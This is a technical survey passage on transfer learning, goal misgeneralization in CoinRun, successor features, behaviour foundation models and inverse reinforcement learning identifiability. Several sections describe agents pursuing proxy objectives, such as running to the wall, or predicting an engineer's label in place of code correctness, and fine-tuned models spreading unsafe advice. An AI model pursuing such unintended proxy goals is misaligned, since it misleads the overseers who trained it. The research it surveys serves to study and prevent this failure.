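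Could the agent guess the head instead? Suppose the representation is perfect, the features are isotropic, all heads have length 1, and the new task's head is a random draw from the source heads. If nothing in the inputs reveals which task it is, the best guess is the average source head, ᾱ, and the expected excess risk is 1 − ‖ᾱ‖². The largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T is at least ‖ᾱ‖², and the eigenvalues sum to 1, so

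expected excess risk without labels ≥ (r − 1)ν.

With r = 10 and ν at its maximum of 0.1, the agent loses at least 90% of the signal. Diverse source rewards make a new head easy to learn from labels but hard to guess without them. If all source heads were identical, the guess would be perfect, but ν would be 0.

Experience without rewards can sometimes help an agent generalize correctly. *CoinRun* (2023) reports this for an agent that kept learning in test levels, where it received no reward information. The agent can learn from such levels that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the designer wanted, so the learning method has to get that preference from another source.

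### Two heads with the same excess risk

Premise 5 has a separate problem, which remains even when the agent has plenty of labelled target data. Excess risk is an average over the target distribution. If two features always take the same value in that distribution, the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) make identical predictions there, and both have an excess risk of zero. But when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the first head predicts a reward of 1 and the second predicts 0.

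The problem is milder, but still present, when the features are imperfectly correlated. Suppose both features and the noise have variance 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.98. A head fit by least squares to m samples has an excess risk of 2/m on this distribution, but about 50/m on one where the features are uncorrelated. With 100 samples, these are 0.02 and 0.5. Testing the head on data like the training data would not reveal the larger error.

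Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a general version for agents in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training may return any agent that is optimal under these distributions, it may return one that pursues the unintended objective under other distributions and does very poorly by the intended one. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct by training on an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

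This result shows what can happen if the training method does not favour either agent. Real methods do favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. But a transfer bound does not distinguish between the two agents, since it covers every head with low excess risk. Observers also cannot simply infer the objective from training behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment.

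### The coin and the right-hand wall

In CoinRun, two natural candidate features are touching the coin and touching the wall at the right-hand end. A coin task has the head (1, 0), and a wall task has the head (0, 1). The outcome depends on both whether the source heads span the two features and whether the features vary separately across levels.

| | Coin always at the wall | Coin and wall vary separately |
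|---|---|---|
| Every task rewards the coin; heads do not span | Any weights that add up to 1 fit the rewards | The rewards single out the coin, but the representation may lose the wall |
| Some tasks reward the coin and others the wall; heads span | Any weights that add up to 1 still fit every task | The rewards determine both features and each task's head |

In the left column, the two features have the covariance matrix

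G = [1 1; 1 1],

up to scale. Changing a head by an amount δ changes its predictions by an average squared amount of δᵀGδ, which is zero for δ = (1, −1). Data from these levels therefore never distinguish the coin from the wall.

Adding wall tasks raises ν from 0 to 0.5, its maximum for two features, and changes nothing else, so the agent gets the same reward in the same place in either task. The heads are diverse, but input coverage still fails, because the constant c in the covariance dominance condition is 0 for any target in which the coin and wall can be in different places. Moving the coin in some levels would improve coverage.

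If the coin's position varies during training, an agent trained only on coin tasks has a reason to pursue coins, even though its heads do not span the features. Its objective may well be right on new coin levels, but it may lack the feature needed for a later task that rewards touching the wall, because nothing in training required it. Task diversity prevents this failure. If training includes both kinds of reward and the agent has separate features for them, it can learn either task, though it then needs some way to know which one it faces.

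### What the CoinRun agent learned

In the experiment in the upper left cell, Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have.

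Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This added inputs that separated the two features, without adding a new reward function. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

The agent's network had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, on top of one shared trunk. In a test with a wall that the agent could walk through, the critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor, however, kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The two heads had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same features. The comparison is not perfectly clean,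 because a critic estimates value and does not act, but it shows that a representation need not determine a single objective.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined the features that networks learn in supervised training in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Accuracy was 38.4% on the kind of image where the networks did worst, such as a bird over the wrong background, but 94% when the background was removed. The networks had features for the birds, but their heads gave too much weight to the background.

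Refitting only the last layer on a small balanced dataset largely repaired such errors, much as the second stage of transfer fits a new head to labelled samples. Refitting works only if the representation has kept the feature. When artificial images paired an easy digit with a hard photograph and the two always agreed, the network did not keep enough information about the photograph. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it improved performance on the worst groups but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

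### How rare the informative levels can be

How much return an agent loses by heading for the wall instead of the coin depends on how often the two are apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal falls more than a threshold C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the remaining levels, pursuing the proxy loses no return. If a fraction p of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most p on average.

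Real training stops at some distance ε from the best average return. If p is at most ε, a proxy-seeking policy can pass as successful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can fall short by more than qC in deployment, where q is the fraction of distinguishing levels there. With p and ε at 0.01, q at 0.9 and C at 0.8, the policy can fall short by no more than 0.01 in training but by more than 0.72 in deployment.

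Their remedy is to minimize regret in the worst level instead of maximizing the average return. Regret is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If a policy's regret is at most ε in its worst level, its average regret is at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same levels.

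In practice, an automated adversary searches for levels where the agent does badly and trains it on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. To prevent misgeneralization, training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of them to be distinguishing levels in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and was given the exact maximum return, largely prevented misgeneralization at every positive fraction they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

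When the same adversary used estimates of the best return instead, it did worse than random sampling in the world with chests. All these methods also need a correct reward signal in the distinguishing levels, so they serve to find the labelled samples that separate candidate heads. They leave the reward function unchanged, unlike methods that choose source tasks to raise ν.

### Why the wall won

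When the rewards don't determine which head an agent learns, it still learns one. Langosco and colleagues expect the learning process to favour proxies that use simpler features or give the agent more frequent feedback than the intended goal does. For example, an agent that had to collect keys to open chests learned to collect keys even when it had more than it could use.

Brown and Young model the choice more explicitly. In their model, training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total value reaches a fixed level V, and more salient features learn faster. Suppose the model applies to the coin and the wall, that their saliencies are s_c and s_w, and that training on one feature has no direct effect on the other. If the coin is always at the wall and both values start at zero, they end at

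coin: V s_c²/(s_c² + s_w²), wall: V s_w²/(s_c² + s_w²).

If the wall is three times as salient as the coin, it ends up with 90% of the value.

In this model, the order of the source tasks can also influence the objective, although ν does not depend on order. If the agent first learns to seek a wall in levels with no coin, the wall already has value V. Later levels with a coin at the wall then add no value to the coin, because the total is already V. If the agent instead trains first on coins away from walls, all the value stays on the coin.

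The experiments showed weaker forms of both effects. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and a feature common to both stages hindered the learning of new features. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences nearly as well. Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed per agent.

Training history also affects fine-tuned language models, although here researchers measure how far a behaviour spreads rather than which objective an agent pursues. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show a behaviour in one context, such as under a particular persona. The behaviour sometimes spread to other contexts. Earlier fine-tuning in the default context could make behaviour learned later in another context spread more widely.

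It also matters where in the network the change is made. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied how undesirable behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, spreads from a narrow fine-tuning domain to others. The rate of the behaviour in new domains rose steadily with its rate in the training domain. After a standard transformation of both rates, the slope was 0.63 when fine-tuning changed only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the top three. If the lower layers act roughly as the shared representation, changes there affect more tasks than changes near the output. Neither experiment varied the diversity of source heads, so neither tests the five-premise argument directly.

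### What diversity still guarantees

Diverse source rewards limit which objectives the learned representation can express and how many labelled samples it takes to teach the agent one of them, but they do not determine which objective the agent pursues before anyone has taught it one.

Developers could correct an agent by training a new head, which takes few labelled samples, if they can label situations in which the plausible objectives differ.

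However, the guarantee applies equally to intended and unintended objectives. If a representation contains both the coin and the wall, either one takes equally few samples to teach, so misleading samples would be as effective as good ones. Better features can also make a wrong objective more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of reward. If the reward model is systematically wrong, improving the world model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

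### Whether simplicity or a description could choose the head

A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that real learners favor some heads over others. If they prefer simple solutions, and the intended objective is the simplest one that fits, premise 4 might hold without any target rewards.

Simplicity alone doesn't reliably predict which objective an agent will learn. In CoinRun, "move right" is probably simpler than "find the coin", but preferences between features also vary between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents generally favoured shape over colour, even though both groups used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm.

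The reply is stronger if the source tasks change which objectives count as simple. Suppose an agent has trained on 50 tasks that reward different objects in random places, and on none that reward a position. It might then need less new learning for an objective that refers to an object than for one that refers to a wall. Brown and Young's model supports this, since value already on the coin prevents the wall from acquiring any. The agent that trained with coins in the last fifth of each level also generalized further than its training levels required, because it then found coins everywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues placed the goal of a maze at random within a region near one corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

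But this version of the reply relies on the source rewards all being about objects. That is closer to the older assumption that tasks come from one distribution than to a condition on their span. The more evenly the source heads cover all directions, the less they favour any one head for a new task, as the inequality with (r − 1)ν shows.

A description of the task could supply the missing information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023) on using descriptions in ordinary language to steer agents toward the correct goal. An agent can use the words "collect the coin" to select a head without any reward samples, provided it has learned what they refer to. If it has encountered them only in levels where the coin was at the wall, it may have learned that they mean "go right".

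## Agents that are told which task to pursue

The most direct way to tell an agent its task is to give it the head as a list of reward weights. The agent then needs no target samples, and premise 4 of the argument about objectives holds by construction. However, the agent may still act poorly on weights it never trained on.

### Evaluating old policies on new rewards

Suppose all tasks share one environment and differ only in their rewards, with task j giving a reward of α_j·h(s, a) for action a in state s. The transitions can be arbitrary, whereas in a low-rank MDP the shared features also describe the transitions. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

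Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of a policy π as the discounted sum of the features it will encounter:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[h(s_0, a_0) + γh(s_1, a_1) + γ²h(s_2, a_2) + …],

where the path starts with action a in state s and then follows π. If the features count coins and keys, ψ^π predicts how many of each the agent will collect. The value of the policy under any head α is then

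Q^π(s, a) = α·ψ^π(s, a).

A new reward therefore requires only a new weighted sum. The agent can learn ψ^π with ordinary reinforcement learning methods by treating each feature as a reward.

To act on a new head α_0, the agent uses generalized policy improvement. In each state, it compares the values of every action under every policy it knows, and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the value estimates are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state as any policy the agent knows. It can do better than all of them, because different policies may be best in different states.

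### The distance to the nearest training task

If the known policies are optimal for the source heads α_1, …, α_T, the loss in value compared with the best policy for α_0 is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (h_max · min_j ‖α_0 − α_j‖ + ε),

where h_max is the largest length of a feature vector and ε bounds the error in the value estimates. The distance term has a short explanation. If two tasks' rewards never differ by more than Δ per step, the return of any fixed policy differs by at most Δ/(1 − γ) between them. Using the neighbour's best policy can cost this amount twice, once because that policy may earn less on the new task and once because the new task's own best policy may earn more there.

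With γ = 0.9, features of length at most 1, a head of length 1 and exact values, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the nearest source head is 0.1 away, the agent earns at most 2 less than the best policy. At a distance of 1 the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing because no two returns can differ by more than that.

It takes 32 source heads to bring every head of length 1 within 0.1 of a source head when r = 2, and at least 7.7 billion when r = 10. Learning the features from rewards can take as few as 10 source heads when r = 10.

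Transfer can work on tasks far outside the range where this bound is useful. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 target positions, using the negative distances to all 12 as features. Each task's head had a 1 for its own target and 0s for the others, so every test head was √2 away from every training head. Performance on the eight test targets still improved during training, probably because reaching nearby targets takes similar movements.

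In another experiment, the agent collected objects whose rewards changed 250 times. It earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. One version of the agent first had to learn h from the rewards of the first 20 tasks, using the multi-task method of Caruana and Baxter, and task diversity matters for that step. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards outside the span of the features.

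### Why spanning heads are not enough for good behaviour

For a fixed policy, value is linear in the head. If α_0 is a weighted sum of source heads with relevance vector w, then

Q^π under α_0 = Σ_j w_j · (Q^π under α_j).

Source heads that span the feature space are therefore enough to evaluate any known policy on any new reward, but their diversity still affects accuracy. For example, if the source heads are (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) and the target is (0, 1), the weights are 5 and −5, so errors in the source values can grow tenfold.

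However, the best achievable value is a maximum over policies, and a maximum of linear functions need not be linear. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with doors to a red room, a green room and an anteroom that leads to a far room. The red room holds three red items, the green room holds three green items, and the far room holds two of each. Entering the red, green or far room collects its items and ends the episode. The table gives values from the hall with γ = 0.9.

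| Route | Successor features | Head (1, 0) | Head (0, 1) | Head (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red room | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Green room | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Far room | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

An agent trained on the heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) knows the first two routes. For the head (1, 1), it correctly values both routes at 3 but does not find the third. Each policy it knows would turn back from the anteroom toward its own room, so the agent evaluates entering the anteroom as a delay that lowers the value to 2.43.

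### Choosing which policies to learn

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) shows when r policies are enough for r features. Transitions must be deterministic, and the agent must be able to collect everything that counts towards one feature without triggering any other. The far room violates the second condition because its red and green items come together. For each feature, the agent learns one policy with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the rest. Generalized policy improvement over these policies then earns the maximum total reward for every head.

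With two features, the training heads can be (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which lie on one line and have ν = 0. These tasks can still yield exactly the right policies because the features are given in advance, even though the tasks would be useless for learning those features.

The guarantee concerns undiscounted reward, so an agent that collects all the items in 10 steps scores the same as one that takes 50. Alver and Precup note that guaranteeing optimality in general would require the best policy for every possible head. On a grid with two types of item, their policies transferred to all the tasks, while other methods for building diverse sets of policies failed.

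A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every head, whether or not the features are independent. The set often grows exponentially with the number of features, according to *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) by Alegre, Barreto and colleagues. They reduce the number of policies by training a second policy that chooses a new weight vector in every state and passes it to generalized policy improvement.

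Two base policies are then enough in the example with the hall. In the hall, the second policy can output (−1, −1), which makes the agent avoid items and enter the anteroom, since items it would collect later count for less. In the anteroom, the policy can output (1, 1), which makes the agent enter the far room. Alegre and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a set of base policies that solves every linear task optimally in this way. The agent still has to learn the second policy.

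### One representation for all rewards

Successor features require someone to choose h or learn it from rewards. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead learn a representation from transitions alone. Their forward-backward representation has two functions, F(s, a, z) and B(s, a), which each output r numbers. The vector z identifies a task, and the policy π_z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.

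Training adjusts F and B until F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) matches the discounted number of visits that π_z pays to (s′, a′) after starting from (s, a), divided by how common (s′, a′) is in the data. When someone specifies a reward function R, the agent computes

z = average of R(s, a)B(s, a) over the data.

F(s, a, z)·z then adds up the rewards of all future visits, so it equals the value of π_z. Since π_z already takes the action that maximizes this value, an exact representation gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward. If the representation is off by ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

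An exact representation is usually infeasible because r must be at least the number of state-action pairs, as Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* Alver and Precup's small grid has about 10¹⁵ states and four actions, so r would have to be about 4 × 10¹⁵. With a smaller r, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, a reward that is uncorrelated with B gives z = 0, so the agent treats it as no reward. Developers who know what future rewards will depend on can reduce the problem by training B on only that part of the state, as Touati and Ollivier did with the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man.

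Training is also circular, because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by learning which states one fixed policy visits, then improving on that policy once for each reward. Their method no longer aims for full optimality, but average zero-shot performance rose by 24% across ten simulated control domains.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

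Researchers call these agents behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that produce near-optimal policies for any given reward with little or no further computation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they had the best zero-shot performance at the time, partly because they handle rewards that no single goal state can express. However, they learn from fixed datasets, so dataset coverage remains a problem, and nobody had yet tested them in partially observed environments. Their complicated training may be unnecessary, since *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtained competitive results by predicting the features of the next state, with a penalty that stops the features from collapsing.

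"Zero-shot" here means that the agent does no further policy training. It may still need labelled target data, because users rarely know the task vector z. A common method is to label stored states with rewards and fit z by least squares, which is the second stage of ordinary transfer. As *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out, least squares minimizes the error over all states and can be inaccurate for the few high-reward states, which matter most to the policy.

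If rewards come from a user's reactions, the agent lacks even this labelled dataset. It must first find rewards by acting, as Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) observe in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*. They use the model's own policies to explore and treat the choice among them much like a bandit problem. The head comes entirely from outside the agent only if the user can write down the reward function or name a target state.

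### What a general agent must know about its environment

An agent that can pursue many goals must have learned a good deal about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for environments with fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input.

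A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

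For a transition probability P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goal depth n = 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9 if it handles goals of depth 901. For rare transitions, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. With P = 0.001 and the first agent's δ and n, it is 0.0047, nearly five times P.

The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The researcher lets the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts at a in s: s′ follows at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If its choice switches when k passes 30, the probability is about 0.3.

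The proof needs only a small set of such goals, so a narrow range of tasks can be enough to require broad knowledge. But the goals must extend over time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. In their experiments with 20 states and five actions, the average error of the extracted model still fell like 1/√n even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and shows that a smaller set of goals suffices.

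The theorem concerns transitions, not rewards, and it assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. If an agent treated every request for the coin as a request for the wall, and vice versa, a researcher who knew about the swap could still extract the same accurate model from it.

### Whether the agent reads the task as intended

An agent can misread even a list of weights, because learned features have no fixed order or axes. If the agent has stored the wall as its first feature and the coin as its second, a head of (1, 0) meant for the coin sends it to the wall. The forward-backward method avoids this problem for target states, because B maps a state to the agent's coordinates. To follow written instructions, the agent must learn from training data how to map them to those coordinates.

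Robotics provides the clearest evidence on how telling an agent which task to pursue can fail. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *LangForce* (2026) compared such a model with a version that received only the images. Across 24 tasks, the model with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of attempts and the version without them in 44.6%.

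*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested the model π0.5 by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. The model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the 40 original tasks and 21.4% at 59 new ones. It failed in all 260 attempts where the instruction named a new place to put an object. The original tasks come from the LIBERO benchmark, which typically has only one task per table layout, so the image alone determines what to do. Adding more layouts with one task each would not help, because the instruction and the layout would still change together.

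Training on several instructions per scene should separate the two, but this only partly worked for Hou and Zhao. Fine-tuning on a single new task raised its success rate from 3.75% to 90%. With five new tasks, success on them rose from 0% to 28% when the training set also included one original task, but only to 4% when it included all 40. Hou and Zhao attribute this to the model's limited learning capacity. However, both five-task runs had the same number of training steps, so each task received far less training in the run with all 40 originals. Neither of the two largest training sets clearly improved the average success rate over all 59 new tasks.

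*APT* (2026) cites several benchmarks in which most models treated instructions as labels for known tasks, and success collapsed on new objects, skills or combinations. *GAE* (2025), however, reports strong generalization to colours, object types and instructions absent from its model's training data, though the developers tested the model themselves.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained language models on instructions with constraints that a program can check, then tested them on kinds of constraint that were not in the training set. A larger and more varied set of training constraints improved the results. Adding constraints from an older benchmark helped mainly on that benchmark and less on the unfamiliar constraints.

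## When several environments determine a reward function

If a robot follows instructions in some scenes and ignores them in others, its developers may want to work out its goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the actions of an agent that presumably maximizes it. Unlike the transfer theorems, results in this field limit what the agent's objective can be. Their main condition is also about diversity and rank, but it applies to the agent's environments instead of the heads.

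### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose an observer knows the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) of an environment and the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The theory usually assumes that the agent earns a small bonus for randomness. At each step it receives the reward r(s, a) plus the entropy of its choice, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. A number called the temperature multiplies the entropy, and here it is 1. If v(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards and γ is the discount factor, the value of action a is

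Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)v(s′),

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − v(s)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)v(s′).

The observer does not know v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every choice of v gives a reward for which π is optimal. Substituting this reward into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), so e^(Q(s, a) − v(s)) is π again. With |S| states, this leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state. Counting gives the same result, since with K actions a reward function consists of |S|K numbers, but a policy has only |S|(K − 1) independent ones.

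Now suppose the observer also sees an agent with the same reward in a second environment. Both expressions for the reward must agree:

log π_1(a|s) + v_1(s) − γ Σ_s′ P_1(s′|s, a)v_1(s′) = log π_2(a|s) + v_2(s) − γ Σ_s′ P_2(s′|s, a)v_2(s′).

This is a linear system with one equation for each state and action, and its 2|S| unknowns are the values of v_1 and v_2. Adding the same constant to all the unknowns preserves every equation, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, this constant is the only remaining freedom, and the observer knows the reward up to an additive constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

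Cao and colleagues express the condition differently, requiring that v_1 or v_2 be constant in every solution of the equations once the logarithms are removed. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into the rank test and proved that the test is necessary as well as sufficient. The two versions agree because, when γ is below 1, any solution with v_1 constant must also have v_2 constant.

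### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms by pressing a red or a blue button, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One possible reward is 1 for every step in room 2. Another is 0.36 for every press of the blue button in either room. The table compares the agent's behaviour under these rewards in three environments. The buttons work the same way in both rooms.

| Environment | Chance that red leads to room 2 | Chance that blue leads to room 2 | Blue presses, room reward | Blue presses, button reward |
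|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Shifted | 40% | 80% | 59% | 59% |
| Swapped | 60% | 20% | 41% | 59% |

In the original environment, the blue button raises the chance of reaching room 2 by 0.4. Under the room reward, this is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is the same amount the button reward gives directly.

Let x be v(2) − v(1), the difference in value between the rooms. The formula for the reward then implies that the reward is x higher in room 2 than in room 1, and 0.36 − 0.36x higher for pressing blue than for pressing red. Every x fits the original environment, including x = 1 for the room reward and x = 0 for the button reward.

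The shifted environment gives the same equations as the original because, although the chances of reaching room 2 are different, the difference between the buttons is still 0.4. The pair therefore has rank 2, and the observer learns nothing new. If the agent has the room reward, its behaviour in the swapped environment implies that pressing blue gives a reward −0.36 + 0.36x higher than pressing red. Only x = 1 satisfies both conditions. The original and swapped environments together have rank 3, which equals 2|S| − 1, so the observer can conclude that the agent wants to be in room 2.

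An observer can use this method to find out an agent's objective, but the theorem does not guarantee that training gives the agent the intended one. If training had produced an agent that wants to press the blue button, the method would correctly return the button reward.

A different discount factor can replace the second environment. In the original environment with γ = 0.5, the agent would press blue 55% of the time under the room reward and would still press it 59% of the time under the button reward. The observer could also assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out the button reward. Rolland and colleagues note that both approaches require the same condition on the transitions.

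### Rewards that no environment can reveal

The rank condition often holds when environments differ in unstructured ways. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. But the condition always fails if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A reward that depends only on the weather never changes what the agent does, so no number of environments can reveal it.

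For the same reason, not knowing this part of the reward is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the observed environments produces an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. Rewards that fit the original and shifted environments may therefore fail in the swapped one.

In one experiment, agents crossed a windy grid with 400 states. Four environments with different wind distributions did not fully determine the reward, but the recovered reward was good enough to train an optimal policy for an unseen wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investments, also with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799 because productivity shocks were exogenous. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly.

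### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, and like the rank of the task matrix, it doesn't measure by how much. Suppose that in a variant of the original environment, blue has a 61% chance of leading to room 2 instead of 60%. The two environments together have rank 3, but in the variant the room reward predicts 59.1% blue presses and the button reward predicts 58.9%. An observer would need to see about 200,000 presses before this gap equaled two standard errors.

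Errors in estimated transition probabilities can cause a related problem by raising the rank of the system. An observer who estimated the original and shifted environments from data would almost certainly find a rank of 3. Rolland and colleagues therefore test whether the second-smallest singular value is larger than the estimation error could explain.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the rank with an angle. For each environment, the functions

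v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)v(s′)

form a subspace of |S| dimensions. Adding any of these functions to the reward leaves the optimal policy in that environment unchanged. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The first principal angle between two environments' subspaces is always zero, because both contain the constant functions. The second, θ, is the smallest angle between the directions that remain after removing the constants. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

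Suppose the observer finds a reward for which both observed agents are within ε̂ of optimal. A policy that is optimal for this reward in any new environment then falls short of the best policy for the true reward by at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the temperature, the discount factor and the size of the problem. Here sin²(θ/2) has the same role as the diversity level ν in the bound for heads. The angle between the original and swapped environments is about 40 degrees. Between the original environment and its 61% variant it is less than half a degree, which makes the bound about 7,000 times larger.

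Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly an observer can go wrong when θ is small. In their example, a reward of 1 for being in the second of two states governs two agents whose actions have almost no effect. The observer could then recover the exact opposite of the true reward, and both agents would still look nearly optimal. In a new environment where one action moves the agent to the second state for good, a policy trained on the recovered reward loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, including the entropy bonus. (The transition formula in the paper has the wrong state index and would give a loss of about 1.1.)

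The constants in the bound are too large for practical use. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies ε̂ by more than 5 × 10¹⁶, even for the original and swapped environments. But in a windy grid, rewards recovered from agents facing north and east winds transferred better to a south wind when stronger winds made the angle larger.

By contrast, a reward learned from a single environment transfers to a new one if the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 follow-up, uses the angles to construct sets of test environments. In some sets, the angle is similar for every pair, and in others it varies widely. The paper summarizes the two results as a trade-off in which diverse environments support broad transfer, while similar ones support transfer between nearby environments.

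### Correcting an agent until it stops making mistakes

An agent that acts for a person may not need to know the person's reward exactly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) ask how many mistakes such an agent makes before it can handle new tasks. The person has one private reward for all tasks, such as a preference for courteous driving, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls more than ε short of the best one, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the optimal behaviour.

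The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible private rewards and acts as if the one at its centre were correct. After a mistake, the person's demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, including the centre. The agent then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown reward weights. The volume can't shrink forever, because rewards very close to the true one always remain. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

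2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065, regardless of the number or order of the tasks. In the worst case, any method makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

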